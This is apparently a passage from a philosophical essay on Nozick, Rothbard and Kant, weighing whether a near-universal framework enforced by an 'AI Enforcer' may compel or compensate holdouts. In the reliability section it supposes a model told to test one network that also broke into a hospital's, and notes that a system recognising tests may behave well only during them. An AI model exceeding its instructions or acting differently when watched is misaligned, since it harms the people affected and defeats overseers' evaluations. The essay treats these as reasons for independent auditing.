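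Childs's reversal would be much less likely under an AI Enforcer. A rival would need comparable AI, and the framework's members could use the third rule to forbid that AI or supervise it on their own terms. But Childs regarded competition as the check on a protector that abuses its power, and that check would disappear too. Mack, who is friendlier to Nozick, has a similar worry about the original minimal state, which has no constitution or separation of powers and decides which competitors are reliable enough to enter its market.

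### Is the Enforcer reliable?

Everyone, including holdouts, has the right to resist procedures that nobody has shown to be reliable. Nozick grants that independents may judge the dominant agency just as it judges them. So a lone independent can object that he doesn't know how the Enforcer reaches its verdicts, and the members can't answer merely that they don't know how his tea-leaf reading works either. If neither side has shown its procedure to be reliable, each may resist the other's.

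Members would presumably start by publishing error rates, but even very low rates might not reassure the holdout. Suppose the Enforcer watches 8 billion people, catches all 20 who are plotting mass murder in a given year, and wrongly accuses only one innocent person in a million. It then accuses about 8,000 innocent people, or 400 for every plotter. Releasing nine in ten of the accused at random, a trick Nozick mentions, would reduce the number of wrongful punishments but also free about 18 of the plotters. The holdout therefore needs to know both how often the Enforcer accuses the innocent and how often it misses the guilty. He also needs some assurance that whoever measured these rates used cases with known answers, such as staged plots mixed with harmless activity that looks suspicious.

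An Enforcer could judge people accurately and still be unsafe because it does more than anyone authorised. Suppose its developers reported that one of their models, told to test the defences of a company's network, had also broken into a hospital's. The holdout would then have good reason to doubt that the Enforcer would keep to four rules, though the incident would not be evidence about false accusations. Because developers have an interest in hiding such incidents, an admission from them would be strong evidence, but their silence would be weak evidence that nothing had happened. To answer the holdout, members would have to publish how often their systems exceeded their instructions and in how many trials. Outside investigators would need access to the full records and would have to repeat the trials after any repair. They would also have to disguise some of the trials, since a system that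 can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

Some of this evidence can't be entirely public. A full account of how the Enforcer finds hidden pathogen laboratories would help people hide them. Nozick's principle allows members to give the information to the person concerned instead of publishing it. The community of 5,000 could therefore send an expert it chose to examine the system in confidence. The state of 20 million is a harder case, because its expert might tell its government what the members wanted to keep secret from it.

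A holdout also can't simply refuse to be convinced that a procedure is reliable; he has to examine the evidence conscientiously. Nozick doubted that others wrong someone by trying him under a good procedure if he trusts only tea leaves or can't follow a description of the court. But two groups may examine the evidence honestly and each still find the other's procedure dangerous, and Nozick knew of no way to settle this that both would have to accept.

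In that case the dominant agency acts on its own judgement because it has the power to. Mack illustrates Nozick's defence of this with two people who notice an abandoned $20 note on the pavement. Either may take it, and the slower one has no complaint if the other gets there first. But in a footnote Mack wonders whether the stronger agency is more like someone who pushes the other aside to reach the money.

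## Whether compensation can stand in for consent

Nozick lets a dominant agency restrain independents, provided it compensates those whom the restraint puts at a disadvantage. As Warren notes, Nozick and his anarchist critics agree that a clear-headed, well-informed person can consent to what would otherwise violate his rights. A holdout has refused consent, so it matters whether compensation he never asked for can replace it.

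"Compelled compensation" can mean a payment to the holdout or a payment from him. Members may compensate a holdout for the restrictions they impose on him, much as governments may replace the wages of people they confine in an epidemic. Or members may charge him, either for protecting him or for the risks he creates.

Billing people for risk is fairly easy to defend. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers letting people take a risk if they pay everyone they endanger, whether or not an accident happens. Suppose the chemistry workshop in the community of 5,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost its neighbours $50 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, and an insurer might cover the risk for somewhat more. Nozick thought paying everyone exposed would be fair but enormously expensive to administer. An Enforcer could probably administer the payments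 cheaply, but it would have to monitor the people it billed.

Insurance doesn't work for harms so large that nobody could pay the claim, such as an escaped pathogen that kills 100 million people. Members who fear such an escape will want to forbid the work that could cause it instead of charging for it. If they do, they may owe compensation to the holdouts they stop.

### The epileptic driver

Nozick gives the example of an epileptic whom other people forbid to drive. He might never have hurt anyone by driving, but nobody can tell in advance. The ban makes others safer, but it costs him a good deal in a society built around cars, since he now needs taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick argues that he shouldn't bear the full burden of everyone else's inability to tell who is dangerous, and that the people made safer should compensate him for what he loses.

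It is hard to state a general rule for when people are owed compensation for being forbidden to do something risky. Nobody owes anything to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using a process that endangers the neighbourhood. Nozick first tried limiting compensation to important activities that nearly everyone does, such as driving. But Russian roulette can also be described as a dangerous way of having fun, and the manufacturer's process as a dangerous way of earning a living, and nearly everyone has fun and earns a living.

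He therefore looked at the person's position instead of the type of activity. His principle of compensation says that people who forbid an action that only might cause harm, to make themselves safer, must compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages. A disadvantage here means being worse placed than people normally are. A manufacturer who loses his only way of earning a living may be disadvantaged, but one who loses his most profitable process and has others is not.

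This is less than full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off, in his own judgment, than he would have been without the interference. Varden reads Nozick as requiring full compensation, and Nozick does use those words at one point. But a few pages later he says that the payment need not return someone to his earlier position, and that if a ban harms someone in two ways but only one disadvantages him, others owe him only for that one. Suppose the community's workshop made both its medicines and the dyes for its ceremonial robes. Members who closed the workshop would have to replace the medicines. They might owe nothing for the dyes, because most people manage without ceremonial robes, even if the community cared more about the robes than the medicines.

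It is also surprising that Nozick lets members forbid a holdout's actions and pay compensation when they could ask for consent. Elsewhere he allows people to cross someone's boundary and pay afterwards only where getting consent first would be impossible or very expensive. One of his examples is a person halfway through six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. He expressly excludes cases where the only obstacle is that the person refuses, and a holdout is usually easy to find and has already refused.

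Nozick's explanation is that the holdout has nothing productive to sell. Buying a car leaves you better off than if the seller had never existed, but paying somebody to stop endangering you only returns you to where you would have been without him. He should therefore receive what he loses by stopping, but no share of what you gain. In Nozick's example, a writer whose research turns up a secret may charge the person it would embarrass for the royalties she would lose by leaving it out, but not the highest price he would pay for her silence. By the same reasoning, members owe nothing to a government that announces a dangerous training run only so that they will pay it to cancel, because it gives up nothing by cancelling.

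In the essay that Mises Daily republished, Rothbard called this the "drop dead" principle. He argued that two people bidding for the same painting would each be better off if the other dropped dead, yet neither wrongs the other by bidding. The example misses part of Nozick's argument. Nozick applies his low price only where the payer gets nothing except a smaller chance that someone will violate his rights, and a bidder has no right to the painting. Whether the low price applies to a holdout therefore depends on whether his activity threatens anyone's rights. A pathogen laboratory does, but the solitary individual who refuses a sensor in his trees does not, so members who want to put one there would have to bargain with him.

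### An independent who spends $200 a year

Suppose an independent spends $200 a year protecting himself. Members forbid him to enforce his rights against them and compensate him with protection that costs $500. They may charge him the $200 he no longer spends, so the net transfer to him is $300. Similarly, the people who stop the epileptic from driving may subtract what he would have spent on petrol and insurance from the taxi fares they pay for him.

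*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* supports that figure only under two conditions. First, the $200 must have been cash. If he protected himself by sitting up at night with a dog, he has no $200 to hand over, and Nozick says the agency may not make him choose between going undefended and taking paid work to afford the premium. Second, he must be unable to afford more, because members owe only the part of the price that he cannot pay without putting himself at a disadvantage.

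| The independent's position | He pays | Members pay |
|---|---|---|
| Spent $200 in cash and can spare no more | $200 | $300 |
| Spent only time and effort and has no cash to spare | $0 | $500 |
| Spent $200 in cash and could comfortably spare another $100 | $300 | $200 |
| Could comfortably afford the whole $500 | $500 | $0 |

Under Nozick's scheme, a rich independent gets no money for losing his freedom to enforce his own rights. Any independent may decline to pay his share of the cost of protection, but he then goes without it and is still banned from enforcing his rights himself. The charge is therefore a price for a service rather than a tax. The yearly contribution under the example framework is different, because a holdout whom members had forcibly included could not decline it.

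Suppose the independent demands $2,000. He may have guessed that members would pay that much to be rid of the problem. Nozick excludes this, because what a person could have gained by bargaining is not part of what he loses through the ban. Or he may truly need $2,000 to feel as content as before. Full compensation would then be $2,000, but the principle of compensation covers disadvantages, not discontent, so it still entitles him only to his subsidised protection.

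Someone else may refuse any sum, such as a woman in the community of 5,000 who believes that God forbids her to live under observation. No amount of money would fully compensate her, so a rule that required full compensation would forbid members to monitor her at all. Nozick's principle treats her refusal the same way as the demand for $2,000. It requires members to make up any shortfall from what people normally have, regardless of why she refuses.

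### Property rules and liability rules

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished two ways the law can protect what a person has. Under a property rule, nobody may take it unless the owner agrees to a price, as in an ordinary house sale. Under a liability rule, others may take it without the owner's agreement if they pay a price set by a court or another outsider, as when a government compulsorily buys a house to build a motorway.

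Suppose a town wants to build a reservoir on land owned by 100 families. Each family's plot would sell for $50,000, for a total of $5 million, and the reservoir is worth $8 million to the town. A deal could therefore create a $3 million gain for the town and the families to share.

Under a property rule, the town might buy 99 plots for $4.95 million. All 100 plots together are worth $8 million to the town, but without the last one it can only resell the others and recover its money. It would therefore pay up to $3.05 million for a field worth $50,000. Every owner would like to be the last to sell, so they all wait. If ten of them hold out for $1 million each, the total cost rises to $14.5 million and the town gives up.

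Under a liability rule, a court awards each owner $50,000 and the town takes the land. Owners gain nothing by holding out for more, and nobody has to find out why an owner refused, which helps because people can invent reasons. But the court awards the same $50,000 to a speculator and to his neighbor, a widow who buried her children in the orchard and would have turned down $3 million. Raising every award by 25% would not help her much, and if judges paid far more to owners with deep attachments to their land, speculators would soon falsely claim such attachments.

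Nozick's principle of compensation works like a liability rule, because members can stop a risky activity by paying the holdout an amount he hasn't agreed to. The case for such a rule is strongest when a single refusal can wreck the whole scheme. The state of 20 million resembles the owner of the last plot, because one escaped superintelligence could harm everybody, however many other states had signed. But the framework works equally well without the solitary individual, so he could not extract much by refusing, and members have little reason to override him.

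In the reservoir case, a court separate from the town sets the price. An Enforcer that took the individual's hilltop for a radar station and also set the price would have a reason to set it low. Nozick also objected that a taker who pays only full compensation keeps the entire gain from the exchange, as the town would keep its $3 million. He saw no reason why one side should get everything. A fairer sum would be what he called market compensation, the price the two sides would have reached by negotiating beforehand, and the best way to discover that price is to negotiate. He dropped this objection only for restrictions on dangerous activities. Owning the hilltop is not dangerous, so on his account members should ask the individual for it.

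### Varden's dilemma

Varden argues that compensation cannot justify Nozick's move from a protection agency to a state, however one reads him. If the agency forbids only unreliable procedures, it takes no right from independents, since nobody has a right to punish people on the evidence of tea leaves. Compensation is then unnecessary, and Nozick has no argument for turning an agency that protects its customers into a state that protects everyone. If the agency forbids all private enforcement, even by people whose procedures are sound, those people do lose a right for which they could be compensated. But Varden thinks that a voluntarist, someone who derives political authority from people's own choices, cannot allow the agency to take that right, even with compensation.

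In her argument, Ann may resist Carl because he reads tea leaves, but this gives her no right against Bob, whose methods she has no reason to fear. If she also stops Bob and compensates him by letting him use her procedures, he ends up doing what she wanted. If Bob then accuses her of theft, Ann's agency chooses the procedure and judges whether he has proved his case. She can impose this on him only because her side is stronger, not because she has a right to. Members of the framework would treat the community of 5,000 in the same way if they closed its workshop because some other community had once made nerve gas, and then sold the 5,000 medicines from a supplier the members controlled.

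Nozick anticipated a simpler version of this objection: if you have a right to forbid something, you need not pay the people you stop, and if you have no such right, you should not forbid it. He replied that you may have a right to forbid it *only if* you pay. His example of an epileptic driver makes this believable, since it seems wrong to let him drive but also wrong to ban him from driving and leave him without transport.

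The same reply helps answer the objection that compensation is superfluous. An independent who may not enforce his rights against members cannot credibly threaten a member who robs him. The payment compensates him for being left defenceless, and he can have a claim to it even if he had no right to judge guilt by tea leaves. But the reply is weaker for him than for the epileptic, because he could learn to weigh evidence. It is strongest for someone whose procedures are sound but who cannot prove it.

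Varden is much harder to answer on Bob's behalf. Ann's right to stop him if she pays him still needs a justification, and Nozick does not derive it from a deeper principle. He admits that he is not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he has not worked out. The best practical answer is to leave Bob alone. Members could examine each independent's procedures and leave alone anyone who passes. An AI Enforcer might do this cheaply, where an ordinary agency would ban a whole group because it could not afford to sort them. That would not help a community whose faith forbids the examination. Varden herself gives up the assumption that individuals have a natural right to enforce their own rights, so on her view a public authority takes nothing from Bob when it enforces them.

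### Can anyone measure the loss?

Rothbard objected that nobody could know how much compensation to pay. If a man buys a newspaper for 15 cents, others learn only that he preferred it to 15 cents at that moment. If a vandal slashes a painting that would have sold for $2,000, the owner may have valued it at far more than that, and asking him doesn't help, because he gains by exaggerating. Rothbard added that the existence of one fervent anarchist whom no payment could compensate for the emergence of a state would be enough to refute Nozick's claim that a state can arise without wronging anybody.

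This objection is serious for full compensation but much less so for the principle Nozick adopts, which requires compensation only for the disadvantages a prohibition imposes. If someone is forbidden to drive, for example, the taxi fares are easy to look up. The anarchist's grief is not a difficulty either, because Nozick holds that making people unhappy wrongs them only if it also crosses the boundary of their rights. Members owe the anarchist compensation for what they do to him, but not for his dismay at what they have agreed among themselves, just as a village that opens a pub owes nothing to a teetotaller who dislikes it.

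However, Nozick's principle is easier to apply because it omits the losses that are hardest to measure, which are often the ones a sincere holdout cares about. A worldwide framework makes this omission worse. A disadvantage is a shortfall from the normal situation, and monitoring becomes normal once nearly everyone lives under it. Members could then put sensors throughout the community's valley and claim that they had disadvantaged nobody. To avoid this result, they would have to compare the community's position with life before the framework, which Nozick's principle does not require.

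Rothbard also objected that Nozick compensates people with protection rather than cash, which they could spend on what they wanted. He quoted Childs's remark that Nozick takes away people's freedom to do without the state and compensates them with the state. Members would make the same mistake if they watched the community and then compensated it with extra protection from the Enforcer. They could easily offer money or medicine instead, but that would help only people who want those things.

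Members might try to make holdouts report their losses honestly by letting each one name a figure, paying it, and taxing the holdout on it every year, so that exaggerating would be expensive. Something like this might work for houses. But a holdout has never agreed to pay taxes, so members could impose the tax only if they already had the authority that compensation was supposed to replace. The scheme would also fail for a holdout who wouldn't sell at any price, because she would have no figure to name.

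### Payment and the right to rule

If Simmons is right to separate justification from legitimacy, payment cannot create a right to rule. A framework that pays holdouts generously is better than one that pays them nothing, which helps to justify it. But the holdout has still not authorised anything. Cashing the members' cheque need not change this, since a man who accepts damages for a broken leg has not agreed to the breaking. (Whether accepting protection creates a debt is a separate matter.)

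Randy Barnett, whom Rothbard quotes, went further and held that compensation never makes an aggression permissible, although paying a price makes an exchange permissible. This is plausible for burglary, but applying it to the epileptic assumes that stopping him is an aggression, which is the point in dispute.

Nozick could accept much of what Simmons says, because his agency does not need a general right to rule. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he calls power "fundamental coercive power" if it does not rest on the consent of the person it is used against. He thinks any legitimacy it has comes from the moral prohibitions that people may enforce. Compensation would then only complete the agency's permission to stop one dangerous activity.

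This defence seems right for narrow restrictions, but it justifies very little else. Once members have paid a holdout, they may keep the workshop closed, but the payment does not oblige him to inform on his neighbours, pay the yearly contribution, or accept future amendments. Members would have to justify each new restriction on him separately, and perhaps pay him again.

### Payment when goods are cheap

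If transformative AI made most goods cheap, members could afford to compensate every holdout. One of Childs's objections is that an agency that compensates independents must raise its prices, which drives away customers, whom it must then compensate too, until only a few wealthy enthusiasts are still paying. This would not happen if protection cost almost nothing. Members would also have no good reason to charge any holdout.

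But cheap protection can reduce what members owe without reducing the holdout's objection. Suppose the price of protecting the independent falls from $500 to $5. Nozick does not let members charge him more than that, so he would pay at most $5, save the $200 he used to spend, and end up at least $195 richer. By the principle of compensation, members would owe him nothing more. If he objected to the Enforcer because he did not want strangers to have power over him, he would object just as much as before.

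When members can pay easily, compensation also loses a safeguard. Nozick expected that a ban would not happen if it hurt the people restricted more than it helped everyone else, because the others would be unable or unwilling to pay enough. That works only if paying is a real sacrifice. Suppose closing the workshop gives each of 8 billion members reassurance worth one cent. Together they could offer $80 million, or $16,000 to each of the 5,000 people in the community. If members became so rich that they would spend a dollar as casually as they now spend a cent, they could offer $1.6 million each. Members with only a faint worry could then raise enough to cover almost any material loss.

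A larger payment does not always make an injury easier to accept. Nozick used the fear of a broken arm to argue against allowing injuries on the condition that victims are compensated afterwards. People can still have this fear when promised $500 more than full compensation, because they fear the injury itself, not the injury and payment together. People who cannot bear being observed may fear observation in the same way. The solitary individual, who trades with nobody, also has little use for money.

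AI might help more by reducing what holdouts lose than by funding larger payments to them. Nozick allowed members to compensate in kind by removing a disadvantage, and here they could try to remove the intrusion. Members who had grown rich through AI could afford to develop sensors that rule out a pathogen laboratory from the edge of the valley and record nothing else. Larger payments would mostly satisfy the holdouts who were willing to accept money for the intrusion.

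## Kant's claim that others may be compelled to enter a civil condition

Immanuel Kant argued that nobody can fully own anything outside a civil condition, meaning life under common public law with courts and enforcement. In his view, someone who refuses to enter a civil condition also keeps his neighbours out of one, so they may force him in. Kant rejected Locke and Nozick's assumption that people have rights they may enforce before any government exists. On that assumption, a government must get its authority from people by agreement or compensate them for what it takes.

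Kant makes this claim most fully in the Doctrine of Right, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). According to Capps and Rivers's *The Postulate of Public Right* (2024), the manuscript reached the printer in disorder, and many philosophers set the book aside as the work of a 73-year-old whose powers were fading. Capps and Rivers take it seriously because Kant's lectures and notes show that he had been thinking about law and government for more than forty years.

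### From holding an apple to owning an orchard

In *The Science of Right* (W. Hastie's translation of the Doctrine of Right), Kant recognises only one right that people have from birth, which is freedom. He defines it as independence from being compelled by another person's will, so far as this is compatible with everyone else having the same freedom under a universal law. It follows that others can't bind you to more than you can bind them to in return. It also follows that some force is rightful, because it only removes a hindrance to freedom. For example, if a man locks a woman in a shed, a passer-by may break down the door to free her.

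This innate right protects a person's body and whatever he is holding. Anyone who wrenches an apple from his hand interferes with him. Owning an orchard is different, because other people must keep out even when the owner is miles away. Kant thought such ownership must be possible, since a law against owning usable things would put them beyond use for no reason. But every claim to own something gives everyone else a duty they did not have before. Suppose the solitary individual in the example builds a hut, then goes hunting for a month. If the hut is his, 8 billion people must stay out of it because of something he did without consulting them.

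In section 8 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant argues that one person's will cannot be a law for everybody, because that would violate their freedom. He also argues that no one has to leave another person's things alone without a guarantee that the other person will do the same. Only a common will that binds everyone, and has the power to enforce its decisions, can provide that guarantee. So full ownership exists only in a civil condition, and a person who claims to own something may compel anyone who disputes the claim to enter one with him.

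Under Section 9, possession outside a state is provisional, meaning that it is held in anticipation of a public law that could confirm it. Kant needed some such right because a state secures what people already have. But provisional rights are weak. On the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's reading, a person may use force to keep his hut only while he is in it, because throwing him out would then also interfere with his body.

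Kant writes in section 9 that if everyone else in the world told one man to give up a possession, their will would still be one-sided and would give them no better legal title than his. Outnumbering a holdout therefore gives the members of a nearly universal framework no authority over him. They can only demand that he join them under institutions that make law for everyone, including him.

### Three defects

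In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) finds three problems in life without public law, each of which requires a different branch of government.

One problem is unilateral choice. Someone who takes unowned land puts everyone else under a new duty. Simmons had argued that this is not unusual, since people impose duties on others when they make a will, occupy a public tennis court or buy a rare stamp that other collectors were saving for. Ripstein replies that wills and public tennis courts already depend on public law. The stamp buyer disappoints his rivals but gives them no new duty, because they already had to leave the stamp alone when someone else owned it. Taking unowned land, however, creates a new duty for others, and Ripstein thinks that duty can bind them only if a legislature has given everyone the power to acquire things in that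 way.

Another defect is that people have no assurance that others will respect their property. Suppose everybody agrees who owns what, but one man has guard dogs and weapons and his neighbour has neither. The neighbour may be prudent to let him take what he likes, but has no duty to respect the man's property while his own is unprotected. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, this is true even before the neighbour is robbed, because nobody is obliged to assume that others are good. People therefore need an executive that can return what others take from them.

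Finally, rights are indeterminate, because general rules do not settle how they apply to particular cases. Two neighbours may honestly disagree about where a boundary runs. It is unclear whether someone wrongs a man at the edge of a cliff by shouting behind him and startling him without touching him. Two people may each believe in good faith that the other is the attacker. Without a common judge, neither side has to defer to the other, so they need a court that can decide for both, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

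Hobbes and Locke blamed the troubles of the state of nature on bias, fear and ignorance. On Ripstein's reading, Kant thinks these troubles would remain even among people with none of these faults. According to a student's notes on his natural law lectures, which Capps and Rivers date to 1784, Kant had earlier said that people could do without a civil condition if they could count on one another to be just and to agree about what is right. Ripstein treats the later view as Kant's considered one.

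The earlier view is easier to accept. Suppose two families without a state have agreed for forty years on how to use a stream. Ripstein would call their agreement a coincidence from the standpoint of right, since either family could withdraw at any time. But if a dispute is only possible, it is hard to see why a third party may use force to make them accept a court. Kant's argument is much more persuasive once people have quarrelled and neither side will accept a judge.

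### Why refusing is a wrong

In section 41 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant says that marriages and households can exist without a state, but nobody is obliged to enter them. In section 42 he states his postulate of public right, which is that people who can't avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and enter a condition in which public law secures what belongs to each. He adds in section 44 that this duty holds however good people are, because each would otherwise be entitled to act on his own opinion of what is right.

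Capps and Rivers describe entering a civil condition as a perfect duty, one people owe to each other and may coerce each other to perform. They also think it matters that Kant first called it a principle and later a postulate. By "postulate", he meant that people must presuppose an ideal of public law even to recognise actual legal systems as law.

Kant's claim that a man who has harmed nobody does wrong by keeping to himself seems strange. Ripstein explains it by separating wrongs against particular people from the wrong of choosing to live in a condition without enforceable rights. Two men who feud over a well outside any state do each other no wrong, because neither has an enforceable right to the well. But both do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain where nobody could have such a right. A solitary man who rejects every common judge may never steal anything, but he alone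 decides where his land ends, so his neighbours' property depends on his opinion. Kant did not think free people should have to rely on having a good neighbour.

This also explains why Kant's neighbours, unlike Nozick's protection agency, owe the refuser no compensation for compelling him. They take away only his claim to judge his own case, which he never had a right to impose on them, and he gets secure ownership of his hut in return.

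It is unclear who may do the compelling, because nobody has public authority before a state exists, and the first people to force others into a civil condition therefore act as private persons. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2026) argues that the duties to create and maintain a state make sense only as moral and indeed ethical duties, though not as duties to perfect oneself or make others happy. That would explain how they could bind people before there was any law. But for Kant, other people usually may not enforce ethical duties, so this reading makes the permission to use force harder to explain.

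Kant's argument also depends on property. Ripstein says there is no direct argument from the innate right to freedom to a compulsory state. If people could not own external things, nobody would have standing to force anyone else into a civil condition. Once a state exists, it must also regulate self-defence, since otherwise anyone could resist its officers whenever he thought they were attacking him.

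Kant's argument might justify compelling the solitary individual to join a state with a land registry and courts. It gives much less support to enrolling him in the example framework, because none of its four rules settles who owns what, including where his boundary lies.

### Enter or leave

In a footnote to *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, in Ian Johnston's 2012 translation), Kant discusses the person who refuses to enter a civil condition. He accepts the usual view that you may not treat someone as an enemy unless he has already harmed you, but only where you both live under the same law. In Kant's view, a neighbour in a state of nature harms you just by being close, because his lawless condition is a constant threat even if he does nothing. You may therefore require him to enter a lawful community with you or "to move away from my neighbourhood".

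The choice between joining and leaving follows from two duties that Kant adapted from the Roman jurist Ulpian. Kant says that you must wrong nobody, even if this means avoiding all society. If you cannot avoid other people, you must enter a society that secures what belongs to each. On this account, a hermit who really gets away from others has also met the demand, so leaving isn't a penalty for refusing to join.

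The demand is also mutual, since neither of you has security from the other. The footnote gives no rule about which of you should move. If the solitary individual had lived in his valley for forty years before anyone founded the framework, he could reasonably tell its members that they had moved into his neighbourhood.

Once the framework covers the whole world, a holdout has nowhere else to go. A defender of the framework could argue that this strengthens the case for making him enter, because the duty to enter a civil condition applies precisely when people can't avoid one another. Kant stressed that people cannot scatter forever because the earth is a globe, and he thought a violation of rights in one place was already felt everywhere.

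This reply is good if circumstances brought people together, but much weaker if one side did so on purpose. In section 15 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant discusses peoples who became our neighbours only through our own will, not through nature or chance, and denies that we may found colonies by force to bring them into a civil union. If members put sensors in a valley that no outsider had visited, they would be creating the contact they then used to justify compelling its inhabitant.

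The second option, leaving, could still be available if it meant giving up influence over others instead of moving away. The footnote supports this reading, because Kant applies the demand to people who can affect each other. The solitary individual, who has an axe and no trading partners, has almost left already. The community of 5,000 could nearly do so by shutting its chemistry workshop and letting members inspect goods at the entrance to the valley. The state of 20 million can't leave in this sense while it trains an AI that could escape and harm people everywhere.

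Kant did not object to peoples who kept apart. He thought China and Japan had acted wisely in restricting European traders, even though Japan admitted only the Dutch and treated them almost as prisoners. Those restrictions protected the countries that imposed them. If a holdout gives up every dangerous capability while the Enforcer can still enter its territory at will, it no longer threatens the members but is still not safe from them. For the holdout to be safe, the members would have to accept limits too, and someone would have to judge whether either side had broken them.

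Such an arrangement might itself satisfy the footnote. Kant lists three kinds of lawful constitution: one for the citizens of a state, one for states dealing with each other, and a cosmopolitan one for individuals and states that affect each other across borders. He limits cosmopolitan right to hospitality, the right of a peaceful visitor to present himself without being treated as an enemy. A treaty between the members and the community, with a shared court for border disputes, would go further than that but still require far less of the community than full membership.

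### States and peoples without states

Kant puts two limits on the right to compel others. The first is that other states may not force a state under a wider constitution, because it already has law inside its borders. He proposes a voluntary alliance for peace that acquires no power over its members. Yet he also writes that, according to reason, states can escape lawlessness among themselves only by forming a state of nations with coercive laws, which would grow to include everyone. Since states don't want this, he accepts the alliance as a substitute.

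Scholars disagree about which arrangement Kant favoured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think he settled on a world republic with power over its member states, while Luigi Caranti thinks he preferred a league that states may leave. Capps and Rivers read him as wanting a loose confederation of republics, much closer to existing international arrangements. The Stanford entry also cites a passage in the Doctrine of Right that seems to allow war to bring about a more lawful condition, which would suggest that others may coerce a state into joining.

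Scholars also dispute whether Kant could exempt states from his argument that individuals may be compelled to enter a civil condition. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he could. She reads the league as a step towards a federation with real powers, but one that states must join voluntarily, because coercion by a powerful despot could destroy the self-government that citizens of a republic already have. A person in the state of nature has no lawful condition to lose. Katrin Flikschuh thinks Kant faces a dilemma. If right requires public coercion, states need a power above them, but a state with a power above it is no longer sovereign in Kant's sense.

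Ripstein tries to avoid the dilemma by denying that states face all the problems individuals do. He compares a state's territory to a person's body. A state does not acquire its territory as a farmer acquires a field, so the problems of unilateral acquisition and assurance do not arise in the same way. Two states can still disagree about which is the aggressor, so Ripstein concludes that they need a court but not a world legislature or police force.

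Kleingeld's answer is the most convincing where a state protects its citizens' rights, but it does not make the neighbours safe. Kant held that before any union of states exists, a threatened state may go to war. If the state of 20 million was about to complete an uncontrollable AI, members might disable its data centres in self-defence. They could not call this punishment, since Kant held that states cannot punish each other because none is another's superior. They also could not rewrite its constitution afterwards, even though 8 million of its citizens wanted to join the framework.

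The second limit protects peoples who have no state. Kant was horrified that European trading powers had treated inhabited lands as if they belonged to nobody. The Doctrine of Right allows newcomers to settle on land used by hunters or shepherds only under a contract that the inhabitants understand and enter freely, which rules out both force and fraudulent purchase. Kant rejected the excuse that the whole earth would still be lawless if everyone had been so scrupulous about using force. He thought it no better than a revolutionary's excuse for committing violent injustice in the hope of later justice.

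This limit is harder to reconcile with the main argument, because peoples without states seem to be in exactly the condition that others may compel them to leave. Anna Stilz addresses this problem through provisional right. If hunters already have provisional claims to land, settlers can't treat it as empty just because no state has registered it. Ripstein, writing about colonialism, locates part of the wrong in governing one people for the purposes of another. Colonists who rule this way cannot claim to enforce a law made in everyone's name.

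Neither answer rules out every forced union. Members might respect the hunters' land, give them equal votes and still make them join. Kant's remark about contact that we choose to create fits his conclusion better, because settlers who sailed across an ocean could have stayed at home. But this reasoning would protect a distant people less if they built a laboratory from which a pathogen could reach everybody.

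Oddly, these limits leave Kant's argument for forced inclusion strongest against the solitary individual, the holdout who endangers others least. The state of 20 million has a government and courts, so members may not force it under a wider constitution. The community of 5,000 either has its own public law and resembles a small state, or lacks it and resembles the peoples Kant wanted to protect from colonists. The individual is neither a state nor a people, so neither limit applies.

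### Can someone respect rights without joining?

Simmons objects that a duty to respect other people's rights does not give anyone a duty to join a particular state. A Frenchwoman who lives near the German border must not rob or injure Germans, but she can fulfil that duty without becoming a subject of Germany. The solitary individual could likewise tell the members that he leaves them alone, and that having good institutions does not explain why he has to join them.

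Helga Varden, defending Kant, replies that people cannot properly respect one another's rights until a public authority defines those rights and applies them impartially. Setting up such an authority is therefore part of treating others justly, rather than a useful way to carry out duties that were already complete. Her reply also helps explain why a person must accept one particular authority. He owes this duty to the people he can't avoid dealing with, so he must accept the authority that settles disputes where he deals with them. The Frenchwoman can stay out of the German state, but if she buys a field across the border, she needs German law to settle its boundaries.

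How well this works depends on the rule. People don't need a legislature to know that they must not murder others. Ripstein himself says that someone who denies that murder is forbidden raises no problem about the meaning of rights, and that others may simply stop him. A solitary individual can therefore obey most of the framework's first rule without joining anything.

Varden's reply is stronger for the third rule. Reasonable people may disagree about when an AI counts as a superintelligence or whether its developers have supervised it properly. If the holdout state chooses the threshold, everyone else's safety depends on its judgment, and if the members choose it, the holdout depends on theirs. This is a good argument for having a common body set the threshold, but it does not show that the body must be the members' existing institutions, or that the holdout must also accept monitoring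 and a yearly contribution.

Kantians often defend an existing state by saying that even a flawed one is better than none. This defence is less persuasive for a world framework, because most people already live in states. If the members refused the holdouts any part in designing a common body, the holdouts could accept Varden's whole argument and still ask for a different body.

### Could an AI Enforcer act for everyone?

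An Enforcer could provide assurance better than any police force if nobody could evade it, but it would have to do so differently. For Ripstein, assurance comes mainly from remedies, since an owner knows he can recover what somebody takes. No remedy can restore people killed by a pathogen, so the Enforcer would have to prevent the attack.

Strength alone would not make the Enforcer a public authority, since a man with guard dogs is also strong. Ripstein argues that without a legislature, an executive and a court are just officials acting on their own choice. If a company trained the Enforcer, wrote its definition of superintelligence and revised that definition whenever an awkward case came up, a holdout who obeyed would be giving in to a powerful private party. Kant called it despotism when a state arbitrarily carries out laws it has given itself, and this company would be doing much the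 same.

The Enforcer would be closer to a public police force if it acted only under the laws of an assembly that represented holdouts as well as members, and the judgments of independent courts. The assembly might set the threshold, and the courts might hear disputes about it. A vote would help the holdout, but Kant did not require one for everyone subject to the law. He denied it to women and to people who depended on others for a living, whom he counted as passive citizens.

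Keeping the Enforcer to this role would be hard. If it had only seconds to decide whether a new laboratory process broke the second rule, it would have to interpret the rule as well as enforce it. A court with the power to overrule the Enforcer could review the decision later and order repairs or compensation. But if the Enforcer learned from its own decisions and nobody reviewed them, its interpretations could gradually replace the assembly's law.

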